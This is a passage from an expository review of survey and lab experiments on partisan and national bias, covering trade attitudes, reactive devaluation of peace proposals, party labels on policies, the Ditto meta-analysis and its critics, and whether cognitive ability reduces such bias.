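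For Canadians, the two levels of support met at roughly 10 foreign jobs, so a foreign job counted about a tenth as much as a Canadian one. For Americans, they did not meet even at 1,000 foreign jobs. Only 22 per cent of Americans favoured a policy that would eliminate one American job for every 1,000 jobs it created abroad. About 110 people read that version, so the true figure could be anywhere from 14 to 30 per cent, but either way most people opposed it. Mutz and Lee conclude that Americans may not consider any foreign gain large enough to justify losing one American job.

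The data don't support taking the exchange rate that literally. Moving from one extreme of the job numbers to the other never shifted average opinion by a full point on the four-point scale in either country. If Canadians really gave a foreign job a tenth of the weight of their own, a policy that created 1,000 jobs abroad for each one lost at home would be worth 99 Canadian jobs to them, and support should have been overwhelming. Respondents noticed who won and who lost, but the number of jobs had little effect on their opinions. Mutz and Lee had predicted this because people treat public goods in a similar way. For instance, how much tax someone will pay to protect the environment depends only weakly on the cost.

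The figure of 10 is therefore imprecise. It marks the point where two nearly flat lines cross, so a small error in the height of either line moves the crossing a long way. If the gap between the lines closes by 0.3 points with every tenfold increase in foreign jobs, an error of 0.15 points would move the answer from 10 to about 3 or about 30. Errors of that size are ordinary when only about 95 Canadians read each version. The comparison between the countries is more reliable. Canadians were more willing than Americans to accept losses at home for gains abroad, and less enthusiastic about gains at foreigners' expense. They also preferred the deal in which both countries gained to the one in which only Canada did, while Americans rated the two the same.

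Mutz and Lee attribute the difference to American enthusiasm for competition. Twenty-seven per cent of Canadians thought that trade took jobs from their country and gave them to others, compared with 50 per cent of Americans, and Canadians scored lower on social dominance. But the question mentioned only "a country that we trade with". Many Canadians probably thought of the United States, and many Americans of China or Mexico, which may have affected their answers as much as any difference in national character.

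How strongly people favour their compatriots also depends on how their party talks about trade. Republicans supported the policy more than Democrats did when America gained and the partner lost, and less when the partner gained, whether or not America gained too. A poll that asked only whether people favour trade would be hard to interpret, since the answer depends on who they imagine will gain.

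### Foreign help in an election

People can legitimately consider the benefit to their own side when judging a trade deal. Election interference is a harder test of myside bias, because most people would say that foreign governments should not do it at all. In *Public Opinion and Foreign Electoral Intervention* (2020), Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks gave Americans scenarios in which a foreign country tried to influence a future US presidential election. They varied which party's candidate the country favoured and how far it went, from a public endorsement to threats to operations designed to change the result.

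Americans were more likely to condemn foreign election interference, lose faith in American democracy and want to retaliate when the interference helped the other party than when it helped their own. Even an endorsement, the mildest form of interference, divided people along party lines. But Americans rejected a military response even when their own party was the target.

Some of this gap is reasonable. A Democrat whose candidate loses because of foreign meddling has lost something that a Republican has not, so she may well want a stronger response. She may also suspect that a government working against her party has worse plans for the country than one working for it. But those reasons justify anger and retaliation better than a different view of the act. People who condemn interference usually appeal to the rule that only citizens should choose their government, whichever party benefits.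 By that standard, a Republican who is unconcerned by foreign help for the Republican candidate is making an exception for his own side, which he can defend as partiality only if he gives up the rule.

Faith in democracy is a different case, because whether foreign help has made an election less fair is partly a matter of fact, and the answer should be the same whichever candidate received it. A partisan could still honestly reach different answers if she believed, for example, that the other party's voters are easier to mislead. But that belief would itself need explaining, and party loyalty tends to produce beliefs of that kind.

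### The nationality of a judge

The International Court of Justice, the United Nations court that settles disputes between states, has fifteen judges from different countries. When they split evenly, the court's president casts the deciding vote. In *Erosion of International Organizations' Legitimacy under Superpower Rivalry*, Han and Li (2024) used this rule to test whether a judge's nationality changes Americans' view of the court.

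In August 2020 Han and Li recruited 1,451 Americans online. The participants were younger and better educated than the country as a whole, so the sample, unlike Mutz and Kim's, was not representative. All of them read that another country had sued the United States for breaking international law, that the judges had split seven to seven, and that the court's president had voted against the United States. One group read nothing about the president's nationality. A second learned that he was Chinese and saw a photograph of the Chinese judge then on the court. A third read about a president from Jamaica, Japan, Russia, Uganda or the United Kingdom, also with a photograph. Participants then said whether they agreed with four statements, such as that the court is necessary and that it should go on making rulings. Han and Li combined the answers into a score for how legitimate participants considered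 the court.

The Chinese judge lowered the score by 7.4 points on a scale of 0 to 100. Judges of the other nationalities made no detectable difference. Most participants still considered the court legitimate, although their own country had lost in the scenario. The Chinese judge mainly affected people who had been lukewarm about the court. Han and Li repeated the experiment in April 2021 with 659 Americans and found an effect of the same size. Among 667 British participants, who read that Britain had lost the case, the Chinese judge made no difference.

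Han and Li argue that rivalry between superpowers explains the pattern. Hostility to China had grown in Britain too, but Britain is not competing with China to lead the world. The results for the other judges suggest that a general distrust of foreigners, or of judges who are not white, is unlikely to be the cause. The study could have missed an effect of several points for the Russian judge. If the three groups were about the same size, fewer than 100 people read about that judge, and the margin of error for that result is about 1.7 times as wide as for the Chinese judge.

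The reaction to the Chinese judge may be partly justified. Han and Li cite research on the court's actual votes which found that judges favour the states that appointed them. An American who thinks a Chinese judge is likely to vote against the United States whatever the law says has some reason to learn less from his vote. That reasoning applies to the ruling, but the four statements were about the court. Its fifteen judges were the same people before and after participants learned which one broke the tie, and all participants had just seen a picture of the full panel or of one of its members.

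Han and Li had the United States lose in every version, reasoning that winners seldom question a court. It would have helped to add a version in which a Chinese president broke the tie in America's favour. If Americans think Chinese judges vote for political reasons, they should find that ruling especially convincing, since it went against the judge's supposed interest. If they just dislike seeing a rival in charge, the court should lose legitimacy anyway. If the president's nationality mattered only when America lost, participants were probably looking for a reason to reject the verdict.

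### Allies that abuse human rights

So far each swap has changed people's verdicts. The clearest exception is an experiment on human rights. American governments often go easier on abusive allies than on other abusive states. *We Only Care What You Do, Not Who You Are* reports two surveys that tested whether the public does the same, one of 1,000 Americans in late 2022 and one of 4,002 in September 2023. The researchers preregistered both, publishing their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data, so they could not pick a favourable analysis afterwards.

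The scenario came from another experiment by Tomz and Weeks, on human rights and war. An unnamed country will have its first nuclear bomb within six months, and the United States could prevent this by attacking its nuclear sites. The country is a democracy, trades little with the United States and is half as strong militarily. Half the respondents read that it imprisons or tortures some of its citizens for their beliefs, and half that it does not. Independently, half read that it has signed a military alliance with the United States, and half that it has not. In the larger survey, support for an attack was as follows:

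| | Respects human rights | Abuses human rights | Effect of abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alliance with the US | 38.3% | 46.9% | 8.6 points |
| Ally of the US | 33.8% | 46.4% | 12.6 points |

Abuses raised support for an attack by 10.6 points, averaged over allies and non-allies. Being an ally lowered support for attacking an abusive country by only 0.5 points. Abuses raised support by 4 points more when the country was an ally, the opposite of what we would expect if Americans excused their allies. A difference of that size could easily be chance, however. The smaller survey had the same result.

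With about 1,000 people in each of its four groups, the study was large enough for its null result to be informative. The 95 per cent range for that 4-point difference runs from about −2 to +10, which excludes an abuse effect much smaller for allies than for others. The experiment is therefore evidence against a sizeable double standard in this scenario, and it deserves as much weight as the positive findings above.

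Americans were a little more reluctant to bomb an ally, but they seem to have treated torture as equally serious wherever it happened. The alliance lowered support for an attack by about 2.5 points on average. This effect was statistically significant on the full five-point scale but not when answers were split into support and no support.

### Why the alliance made so little difference

Part of the explanation may be that both countries in the human rights experiment, the ally and the non-ally, were foreign to the respondents. By contrast, in Mutz and Kim's survey Americans stood to lose their own jobs. In the election scenarios a respondent's own party won or lost, and in the court case the respondent's own country did. An alliance is a practical arrangement between governments, and few people build an identity around one. It is even less likely to matter when the ally is unnamed, has no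 history and is described in a single sentence.

People sometimes treat two foreign countries differently. Kraitzman, Etienne and Albarracín (2024), in *How civilian casualty information shapes support for US involvement*, ran a panel survey and four experiments on the war in Ukraine and on invented wars between an ally and an adversary of the United States. Reports of harm to civilians made Americans more willing to support US involvement, partly by increasing their empathy, but only when the victims were the ally's civilians.

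This is weaker evidence of a double standard than it appears, because the question was whether the United States should help the ally. Even someone who grieves equally for civilians in both countries has reason to send Ukraine air defences because of Ukrainian deaths but not Russian ones. If Americans were equally concerned about both, we would expect Russian deaths to make them less willing to help Ukraine. A better question would apply to both countries in the same way, such as whether to send medical aid for the wounded or whether a particular strike on a town was a war crime.

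The comparison country may matter more than the ally, since people may hold enemies to a harsher standard without holding friends to a more lenient one. Kraitzman and colleagues compared an ally with an adversary, and the Cold War questionnaires compared the home country with its enemy, but the human rights experiment compared an ally with a country that merely had no alliance. Han and Li's results fit this account, since Americans reacted to a judge from their main rival but treated the British judge, from a close ally, much like the Ugandan one. Repeating the human rights experiment with the same scenario and a declared rival would test the idea.

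The scenario itself may have made the alliance matter less to respondents. The researchers raise the possibility that an ally about to acquire a nuclear bomb without American consent looks unreliable. Respondents also read that the bomb would let the country blackmail or destroy others, which may have made a signed treaty seem minor. Other surveys, which asked about sanctions and foreign aid instead of bombing, have found Americans more lenient towards strategic partners that abuse human rights, though at least one survey on aid found no difference. People may go easy on a partner when the alternative is a cut in aid, but judge differently when the alternative is a nuclear-armed state that tortures its citizens.

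The tariff experiment by Imas and colleagues also varied the foreign country, randomly naming China, Mexico or Canada as the tariff's target, and it too found little difference. Support did not differ significantly by target, even though China was a rival and Canada an old ally. The margins of error are wide enough to hide a gap of several points, but Americans in 2025 were clearly not reserving their support for tariffs on a rival. The researchers did not tell participants why the government wanted the tariff, but told all of them that prices at home would rise by 15 per cent. Fewer than a third supported it.

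Sympathy for a foreign country can depend on features unrelated to treaties, such as the race of its people. *More Equal than Others* (2026) used AI-generated images to vary the apparent race of the people in a hypothetical country under invasion. White Americans supported the country less when its majority was Arab or Asian than when it was white, but they did not penalise a Black majority. Race also affected their estimates of the country's material capabilities, which partiality would not excuse even if it might excuse the difference in sympathy.

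## Experiments that change who proposes a policy or what a study finds

In most of the experiments so far, changing the country also changed who would gain or lose. An American who likes a deal because it creates American jobs may simply care more about Americans. Researchers can reduce the influence of that motive by changing only who proposed a policy and keeping its terms, winners and losers the same. But readers may still learn something about the policy from who proposed it, and much of the debate over these experiments is about how much.

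### Offers from the other side

Reactive devaluation is the tendency to rate a proposal lower because the opposing side supposedly offered it. Lee Ross and Constance Stillinger, psychologists at Stanford University, first demonstrated it in the 1980s, and *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution* (Ross, 1995) reviews the early work. In one study, interviewers asked pedestrians about a plan for the United States and the Soviet Union to make deep cuts in their nuclear arsenals. Of those who heard that the plan came from President Reagan, 90 per cent thought it was even-handed or favoured the United States. The figure was 80 per cent when the plan was attributed to a group of policy analysts and 44 per cent when it was attributed to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. Compared with the analysts, Reagan's name raised the figure by only 10 points, while Gorbachev's lowered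 it by 36.

Another study used a dispute at Stanford, where students were pressing the university to sell its shares in companies that did business in apartheid South Africa. The researchers described two compromises. The university could immediately sell its shares in companies that dealt with the South African police or army, or it could wait two years and then sell all the shares if apartheid had not begun to end. When students read that the university was about to adopt the two-year plan, 85 per cent considered the immediate partial sale the bigger concession. When they read that it was about to adopt the partial sale, only 40 per cent did. When neither plan was imminent, 69 per cent did. Some of this shift may have little to do with opponents, since people sometimes want what they can't have and lose interest in what they are offered.

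In *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*, Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002) showed Israeli Jews a real peace plan that Israelis had written. Those who believed it was Palestinian rated it less favourably than those who believed it came from their own government.

Maoz and colleagues then ran the reverse test with a plan that Palestinians had written, this time questioning Arab citizens of Israel as well as Jews. Each group rated the plan lower when it was attributed to the other side. The Cold War questionnaires lacked this check. If Palestinian plans just had a bad reputation, both groups would have rated the plan lower when it was labeled Palestinian.

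Some Israeli Jews also treated their own government as the other side, so citizenship is only a rough guide to which side a person is on. Maoz and colleagues compared hawks, who oppose giving much up to the Palestinians, with doves, who favour compromise. When a proposal supposedly came from the dovish Israeli government of the time, hawks thought it relatively bad for Jews and good for Arabs, while Arab participants thought it bad for Arabs and good for Jews. Both groups could be right only if they were using different standards. Doves showed no such pattern.

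In their third study, Maoz and colleagues looked at construal, meaning how people interpret the terms themselves. Two people may disagree about a clause because one likes its terms and the other doesn't, or because they think it promises different things. Peace plans are full of wording that can be read in different ways. For example, a plan that a later team wrote for an experiment commits Palestinians to "work towards the cessation of violent actions against Israelis", and readers have to decide how hard they will work. Someone who believes an Israeli delegation drafted the clause will probably picture something stricter than someone who believes a Palestinian delegation did. If so, their ratings differ because they are in effect rating different plans.

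### A replication in two languages

That plan comes from Leigh Grant and colleagues (2022), who repeated the experiment with 307 Jewish Israelis in *Lingua Franca as a Hidden Barrier to Conflict Resolution*. They varied which delegation had supposedly presented the plan and which language people read it in. All the participants were native Hebrew speakers who knew English well. Participants rated from 1 to 9 how pro-Israeli the plan was, how fair it was to Israelis and how much they agreed with it, and Grant and colleagues averaged the three ratings.

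| | Plan in Hebrew | Plan in English |
|---|---|---|
| From the Israeli delegation | 6.32 | 5.19 |
| From the Palestinian delegation | 5.57 | 4.55 |

Across both languages, the plan scored 5.78 when presented as an Israeli proposal and 5.09 when presented as a Palestinian one. This 0.69-point gap is a Cohen's d of about 0.34, less than half the effect in the car experiment. The gap did not vary with participants' political attitudes, but the sample leaned left and secular and may have included few committed hawks.

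The plan's language affected ratings more than its author did. Reading the plan in English lowered its score by about 1.07 points (d = 0.54), whichever delegation had presented it, and a Palestinian plan in Hebrew scored higher than an Israeli plan in English. Grant and colleagues attribute this to emotion, since English readers felt more hatred and less sympathy. Because translating a plan doesn't make its terms worse for Israel, the language effect makes it harder to believe that the smaller effect of the author is entirely due to careful inference.

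The source affects how people respond to appeals as well as plans. *The impact of third-party communications on the Israeli-Palestinian negotiations* describes an experiment in which Israeli Jews read the same appeal for Israeli concessions from either an American or a Palestinian source, and responded more favourably to the American. This resembles the finding that 80 per cent trusted the policy analysts' arms plan, and it is one reason mediators sometimes present one party's private suggestion as their own.

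### What an offer reveals about its worth

The people in these experiments may have had a good reason to consider who proposed a deal. An opponent who offers a deal presumably expects to benefit from it, so the offer itself is evidence about its value. Malhotra and Ginges (2010), in *Preferring balanced vs. advantageous peace agreements*, accept this as reasonable when people are unsure what a proposal is worth.

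Who proposed a plan could be strong evidence of whether it is good. Suppose an Israeli knows nothing about a plan's terms and thinks it equally likely to be good or bad for Israel. She also believes that a Palestinian delegation would propose 20 per cent of all the plans that are good for Israel and 60 per cent of those that are bad for it. Out of 50 good plans and 50 bad ones, the delegation would then propose 10 good ones and 30 bad ones. On learning that the plan is Palestinian, she should lower her estimate of the chance that it is good for Israel from 50 per cent to 25 per cent.

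Now suppose she has read the terms and is 90 per cent sure they are good for Israel. Of 100 such plans, the delegation would propose 18 of the 90 good ones and 6 of the 10 bad ones, so learning that it proposed this one should lower her estimate only to 75 per cent. If the terms had made her 99 per cent sure, her estimate should fall to 97. The author's identity should therefore matter much less to someone who understands the deal than to someone who knows nothing else about it.

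If people were only drawing sensible inferences from who made a proposal, reactive devaluation should nearly disappear when the proposal is clear. Malhotra and Ginges cite experiments in which it did not, and others in which negotiators devalued offers from people they did not regard as opponents. The Stanford students had descriptions of both plans. They could infer from the university's choice which plan the trustees found cheaper or less embarrassing, but most of them presumably cared about the effect on apartheid, and the trustees knew little more about that than the students did.

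The defence also assumes that what is good for one side is bad for the other. Negotiation researchers call this the fixed-pie bias when the deal could benefit both. Malhotra and Ginges quote an American congressman, Floyd Spence, who reasoned that the Russians would sign only an arms treaty that was in their interest, and that such a treaty could not be in America's. But both countries stood to save money and reduce the risk of a war that neither would survive, so a Soviet offer was good evidence that the Soviet Union would gain but much weaker evidence that the United States would lose.

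An opponent's support for a deal is good news in one respect, because a deal that only one side wants will probably collapse. Malhotra and Ginges tested whether people take this into account. In 2006 an Israeli polling firm telephoned 450 Israelis about the Geneva Accords, a two-state agreement that unofficial Israeli and Palestinian delegations had negotiated in 2003. Each person imagined a recent poll of Israelis and another of Palestinians, then said whether they would vote for the agreement. The table gives the percentage who said they would.

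| | Most Palestinians support it | No information on Palestinians | Most Palestinians oppose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most Israelis support it | 59.2% | 58.3% | 54.2% |
| No information on Israelis | 49.0% | 54.8% | 48.8% |
| Most Israelis oppose it | 36.0% | 29.8% | 52.1% |

Palestinian opinion made no overall difference. Support averaged 48 per cent when most Palestinians were in favour and 52 per cent when most were against, a gap that chance could easily explain. The opinion of other Israelis mattered much more. Malhotra and Ginges also found that people were more willing to vote for the agreement when Israelis and Palestinians felt the same way about it (55 per cent, compared with 46 per cent when they differed), apparently because they thought such a deal was more likely to last.

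That second finding is shakier. It falls just short of statistical significance, and most of it comes from the bottom row, where Israelis who heard that their compatriots disliked the agreement were 16 points more willing to vote for it if they heard that Palestinians disliked it too. This could reflect a preference for balance, but reactive devaluation would produce the same result. With about 50 people in each cell, the difference could also be chance. Nor were the polls very convincing. People who heard that most Palestinians supported the agreement rated that claim 3.5 on a seven-point scale, against 3.0 for people who heard the opposite, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of Palestinian support.

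*The effect of news coverage concerning the opponents' reaction* reports an experiment in which Israeli Jews read a news report about a concession that Israel had proposed. They viewed the concession more favourably when the report said that the Palestinians had rejected it than when it said they had accepted. Israel made the proposal in both versions, and only the reply differed. A rejection might be evidence that the concession was smaller than it looked, which would justify viewing it more favourably. But a reader who wants peace should also be disappointed by a rejection, since the offer has failed.

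The fact that an opponent proposed a deal is evidence about whether it is fair, but the experiments suggest that people give this fact more weight than it deserves. Nobody seems to have measured both the weight people give it and the weight they should give it in the same people. One way would be to ask people how often the other side proposes fair deals, then check whether their ratings change by as much as their own answers imply.

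### A party's name on a policy

The psychologist Geoffrey Cohen (2003) used the same design within one country. He gave American students either a generous welfare policy or a strict one. With no party attached, liberal students preferred the generous policy and conservative students the strict one. Other students also read that either most Democrats or most Republicans in Congress strongly supported the policy. These students followed their party almost regardless of the policy's content, so liberals backed a strict policy if Democrats had endorsed it. Afterwards they denied that the party had influenced them, although they thought it would influence other people, especially their political opponents.

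Cohen also found that the party label changed what students assumed about the facts of the policy and the moral values behind it. For example, a liberal who reads that Democrats support a strict policy may assume that it contains safeguards for poor families that the text does not mention. Maoz and colleagues suspected something similar about peace plans.

Ditto and colleagues calculate a correlation of 0.696 between the policy's party label and students' approval, which is a very large effect (a d of about 1.9). That figure comes from only 79 students, though, and larger studies have found smaller effects. The correlation was 0.29 in an experiment on health care with 1,633 Americans and 0.495 in one on several social policies with 759. In a few studies, including one of opinion on outsourcing, party made no measurable difference. Students in 2003 also knew what their party was supposed to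 think about welfare but had little direct experience of it. These conditions make people more likely to follow their party, so Ditto's concession about unfamiliar policies applies here.

Justwan, Baumgaertner and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Evidentiary Standards in the Realm of Citizen Policy Evaluation*, studied the standards people set before they judge a policy. In August 2023 they described a hypothetical economic policy to Americans as written by Democrats, Republicans or both parties, and asked respondents what outcomes they would need to see before judging that it had worked. Both Democrats and Republicans set a lower standard for their own party's policy.

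This is closer to the double standard people mean when they accuse each other of bias, because participants chose the standard before seeing any results. But it may not be an error, since someone who already expects a policy to work needs less new evidence to be convinced that it did. The fairer question would be how strongly a given result, such as a one-point fall in unemployment, counts in the policy's favour. The answer to that should not depend on which party proposed the policy.

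Justwan and colleagues also found that people were less likely to consider long time horizons or alternative causes when both parties had written the policy. When only one party had written it, people were apparently more likely to ask some of the questions a good evaluator asks, such as whether the economy would have improved anyway. Giving bipartisan policies less scrutiny may be reasonable if agreement between rivals is a sign of quality, but it is a bad habit when both parties are wrong.

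Party labels do not always change people's judgments. In a survey experiment reported in *A Political Spectrograph* (2025), Americans rated political statements, and half of them also saw a label such as "A Democrat says". In almost all cases the label made no significant difference to their agreement. But the labels always matched the statements, so one from the Democratic pool was attributed to a Democrat or left unlabeled, and never attributed to a Republican. Most people can guess which party a typical political statement comes from, so the labels added little information. Cohen's labels had an effect partly because they contradicted what students would have guessed.

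### Studies that reach the opposite conclusion

Another kind of experiment keeps a study's method the same and reverses its result. Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper (1979) ran the classic example on 48 Stanford students, half firm supporters of the death penalty and half firm opponents. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't. One method compared murder rates in the same states before and after they adopted the penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. Lord and colleagues swapped the results between the two methods for half the students, so a general preference for one method could not explain how students rated the studies.

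Students on both sides judged the study that agreed with them to be better research. The correlation was 0.52 among opponents of the death penalty and 0.74 among supporters, though with 24 people on each side the difference between those figures means little. Every student saw both results, which gave them a chance to notice that they were applying different standards. They probably believed that they had found real flaws in the study they disagreed with, since every study of this kind has some. The before-and-after comparison ignores everything else that changed in those years, and the comparison of neighbouring states ignores every other difference between them.

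Participants on both sides also said that reading the two studies had strengthened their original opinions. By their account, the mixed evidence had pushed the sides further apart, but such self-reports are less reliable than comparing attitudes measured before and after.

Lord and colleagues objected to the students using evidence they had already discounted to strengthen the belief that had led them to discount it, not to scepticism about surprising results. Suppose a man is 80 per cent sure that the death penalty deters murder, which is odds of 4 to 1. Two equally good studies with opposite results should cancel out and leave him at 80 per cent. If he triples his odds for the study that agrees with him but divides them by only 1.5 for the other, which he assumes is flawed, his odds rise to 8 to 1 and he is 89 per cent sure. He has counted his prior opinion twice, once as a reason to doubt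 the study and again when he adds up the evidence.

The effect in Lord and colleagues' experiment was also unusually large. Ditto and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.248 across six experiments on the death penalty, including this one. The correlation in the largest of the six, which had 433 participants, was 0.17. Lord and colleagues chose only students with firm views, which widens the gap between the sides, while later studies mostly accepted anyone who volunteered.

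### Fifty-one experiments together

Ditto and colleagues combined results of this kind because single experiments vary so much. They found more than 1,500 articles, chapters and dissertations, 48 of which met their criteria for closely matched information. They included only American participants, because liberal and conservative mean different things in other countries. Most of the original researchers had wanted to show that partisan bias exists and had not reported results for liberals and conservatives separately, so Ditto and colleagues wrote to them for the data. For 10 articles, the data no longer existed or nobody replied. The remaining 38 articles supplied 51 experiments with 18,815 participants. Of these experiments, 27 changed the source, as Cohen's did, and 24 changed the content, as the death penalty study did.

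For each experiment they calculated r for all participants, for liberals alone and for conservatives alone, with a positive value meaning that people rated agreeable information higher. To average the results they first applied a standard transformation

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

which makes the uncertainty of a correlation depend almost entirely on the number of participants. They then used a random-effects model, which assumes that the true size of the bias differs from one experiment to the next. This limits the influence of the largest studies. By this method the health care experiment with 1,633 people counts only about two and a half times as much as the death penalty experiment with 48.

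| | Average r | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | 0.245 | 0.208 to 0.280 |
| Liberals | 0.235 | 0.192 to 0.276 |
| Conservatives | 0.255 | 0.205 to 0.304 |

The bias was statistically significant in 39 of the 51 experiments. It was about the same size whether the experiments changed the source or the content, and across students, online volunteers and nationally representative samples. Ditto and colleagues tested whether conservatives are more biased than liberals and found no meaningful difference.

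The narrow confidence interval describes uncertainty about the average effect, but true effects vary widely from one experiment to another. Ditto and colleagues would expect the true effect in a new experiment to fall between 0.003 and 0.486, or from almost nothing to a large effect. On the same scale, the effects for the two questions in the car experiment are about 0.32 and 0.38. Both are well above average, but 13 of the 51 experiments found a correlation of 0.32 or more, so the car result is not unusual compared with research on American party politics.

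The true average may also be lower than 0.245. Published experiments averaged 0.266 and unpublished ones 0.139, which suggests that journals, or the researchers who submit to them, prefer larger effects. Ditto and colleagues found no sign that small studies with weak results were missing from their collection, but checks for this detect little when the true effects vary as much as they do here. If the unpublished experiments are the better guide, a typical d is nearer 0.3 than 0.5.

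### The dispute with Baron and Jost

Jonathan Baron, who ran the study of students' notes on abortion, and the political psychologist John Jost replied in the same journal in 2019. Their most important objection was that the experiments did not measure bias, because it is "perfectly rational to evaluate new information on the basis of prior beliefs".

Ditto and his colleagues answered that they had anticipated this by keeping only experiments that asked for a judgement of the new information itself. This is only a partial answer, because 35 of the 51 experiments used policies or politicians' behaviour, and approving a welfare bill is not the same as rating evidence. A better answer from their own data is that the average bias in the other 16 experiments, which used scientific evidence, was 0.268, slightly higher than the 0.235 for policies and behaviour. If sensible trust in one's party had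 produced most of the effect, the bias should have been clearly larger where people judged unfamiliar policies.

Ditto and colleagues also named three experiments that they thought no account based on prior beliefs could explain. One was the ambiguous ballot mark. In another, people judged a dirty campaign trick by their own or the opposing party. In the third, they watched a video of a protest, the cause of which varied, and decided whether the protesters had intimidated anyone. These are good test cases, because believing that one's own side consists of better people gives no reason to read a ballot mark differently. But the results are uneven, with a correlation of 0.366 for the protest and 0.194 for the campaign trick. For the ballots, where bias would be hardest to excuse, it was 0.041 in a sample of 100, which is indistinguishable from zero.

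Baron and Jost objected that liberals and conservatives had scored equally because researchers chose issues on which both sides would show the same bias, describing them as "handpicked in part to avoid ideological asymmetries". Ditto and colleagues replied that few of the original researchers had been comparing the two sides, and that the issues included many of the most contested in American politics, such as abortion, gun control and immigration. They also doubted that anyone could define the full set of political issues from which to draw a fair sample.

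The meta-analysis found equal bias in liberals and conservatives only on average. In the health care experiment, the correlation was 0.449 for conservatives and 0.106 for liberals. In a 2013 experiment on social policies, it was 0.536 for liberals and −0.201 for conservatives, who gave higher ratings to the version that went against their side. A different selection of issues could have made either side look more biased on average, so the meta-analysis is strong evidence that both sides show the bias and weaker evidence that they show it equally.

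Baron and Jost's remaining complaint was that social psychologists feel pressure to present left and right as equivalent. Ditto and colleagues pointed to the opposite risk, since most social psychologists are liberals. Their evidence included swap tests on psychologists themselves. In a 1975 study, liberal psychologists who reviewed a manuscript rated it as better and more publishable when its results reflected well on a left-wing group. A 1985 study found that boards reviewing research on human subjects were less likely to approve a proposal when the expected finding was discrimination against white men than when it was discrimination against ethnic minorities. Training in research methods evidently does not remove the bias, though both studies are decades old.

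Baron and Jost also argued that liberals could count as less biased because their beliefs are closer to the facts. Ditto and colleagues think this confuses accurate beliefs with unbiased reasoning. Two people who weigh evidence the same way can reach different conclusions if one reads more accurate newspapers, and someone can hold a true belief for bad reasons. A swap test gives both sides the same information, so it can detect a difference in how they weigh it, but it can't show whose opinions are correct.

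No later meta-analysis seems to have pooled matched experiments of this kind, and 0.245 is still the figure usually cited. The closest is a 2024 analysis by Mubashir Sultan and colleagues, which combined the answers of more than 11,000 Americans in misinformation experiments. It also found that people were more willing to believe headlines that suited their politics. But a headline favorable to Democrats and one favorable to Republicans usually report different events, and one may be more plausible than the other, so the result is not directly comparable with 0.245.

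## Who shows the bias: intelligence, numeracy and thinking style

The average of 0.245 that Ditto and colleagues calculated is for whole groups, and some people in those groups were presumably more biased than others. Psychologists have tested whether intelligence reduces the bias, makes no difference or makes it worse. A reduction seems plausible because intelligent people make fewer errors on most laboratory reasoning problems. All the evidence is correlational, because researchers cannot assign people to be intelligent. Intelligent people also differ from others in schooling, in what they read and in how strongly they hold their opinions.

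### Able students were no less biased

In two experiments with 1,484 university students, Stanovich and West (2007) compared students whose sex, smoking, drinking or religious beliefs gave them different stakes in a factual claim. Neither experiment swapped a country or party. Smokers were less willing than non-smokers to accept that second-hand smoke damages health, for example, and very religious students were more willing than others to accept that religion makes people honest.

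Stanovich and West then looked at whether the gap varied with ability. Suppose that among the less able half of the students, non-smokers rate the claim about smoke at 4.8 on a six-point scale and smokers rate it at 4.0. If the more able half give it 5.2 and 4.4, both ratings are higher but the gap is still 0.8. Across eight comparisons, they found very little evidence that the gap was smaller among more able students.

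This design is less controlled than a swap test, because smokers and non-smokers differ in more than their stake in the answer. The gap also does not show which group is wrong, since non-smokers may exaggerate the danger.

In three experiments published in 2008, Stanovich and West asked more than 1,200 people to evaluate arguments on disputed issues such as abortion. Participants rated arguments for their own side more highly, and those with greater cognitive ability did so just as much. The strength and content of a participant's existing opinion did predict the size of the bias. They also examined 15 policy positions on which students showed the bias. As with the Ford Explorer, the bias was not smaller in the more able group on any of them.

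The psychologist Paul Klaczynski gave people descriptions of badly designed experiments, some of which supported their opinions and some of which contradicted them. People with better verbal ability criticised both kinds more skilfully, but everyone was harsher on the experiments that contradicted their opinions, and how much harsher they were did not depend on verbal ability.

Most of these participants were university students, which matters because a narrow range of ability weakens any correlation with it. If r is the correlation in the whole population and u is the students' spread of ability as a fraction of the population's, the correlation among students will be about

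ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Suppose the true correlation between ability and bias is −0.30 and students vary 70 per cent as much in ability as adults in general. The formula for range restriction then gives a correlation of −0.21 among students, which an experiment with 400 people would usually detect. A restricted range could therefore hide a weak relationship but not a moderate one, and several of the correlations in this work were zero. Student samples still provide no evidence about adults who score well below them.

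### Why ability helps with logic problems

The result was surprising because ability does reduce belief bias. In one logic problem, the premises are that everything people smoke is good for the health and that people smoke cigarettes, and the conclusion is that cigarettes are good for the health. More intelligent people are better at recognising that this argument is valid even though its conclusion is false.

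Stanovich and West attribute the difference to the instructions. The instructions for the logic problem tell people to set their beliefs aside, and those with more mental capacity are better at doing so. The abortion task includes no such instruction, and someone who doesn't notice that her opinion is affecting the grade she gives has no reason to correct for it, however able she is.

Stanovich and West's account fits between-subjects experiments best, since nothing in them prompts a comparison. It also predicts that intelligence will start to matter once a task tells people to set their opinions aside. Some experiments with numbers come close to testing this, because they ask people only what a table of results shows. The results don't fit the prediction well. As the replications below show, people with more numerical skill read such tables better but remain just as partial to the answer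 that suits them. Perhaps a request to interpret data is too weak a warning, since few people would take it to mean that they should ignore what else they know about gun control.

### Motivated numeracy

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, argues that skill can make the bias worse. His main evidence is an experiment that he, Dawson and colleagues describe in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*. In the spring of 2013 they tested 1,111 American adults on numeracy, the ability to understand numbers and the habit of using them carefully. Each participant then read about one invented study and said what its results showed.

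Some participants read about a skin cream. Suppose that 150 of the 200 patients who use it get better and 50 get worse, while 85 of the 100 who don't use it get better and 15 get worse. A hurried reader notices that 150 is more than 50, or more than 85, and concludes that the cream works. But 75 per cent of users improved, compared with 85 per cent of non-users, so the results suggest that the cream does harm. Kahan and colleagues chose numbers for which both shortcuts gave the wrong answer. They switched the column headings for half the participants to reverse the correct answer.

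For the remaining participants, the same numbers described cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns, and the columns showed in how many cities crime fell or rose. The correct reading depends only on the numbers, so it should not matter whether they concern rashes or guns.

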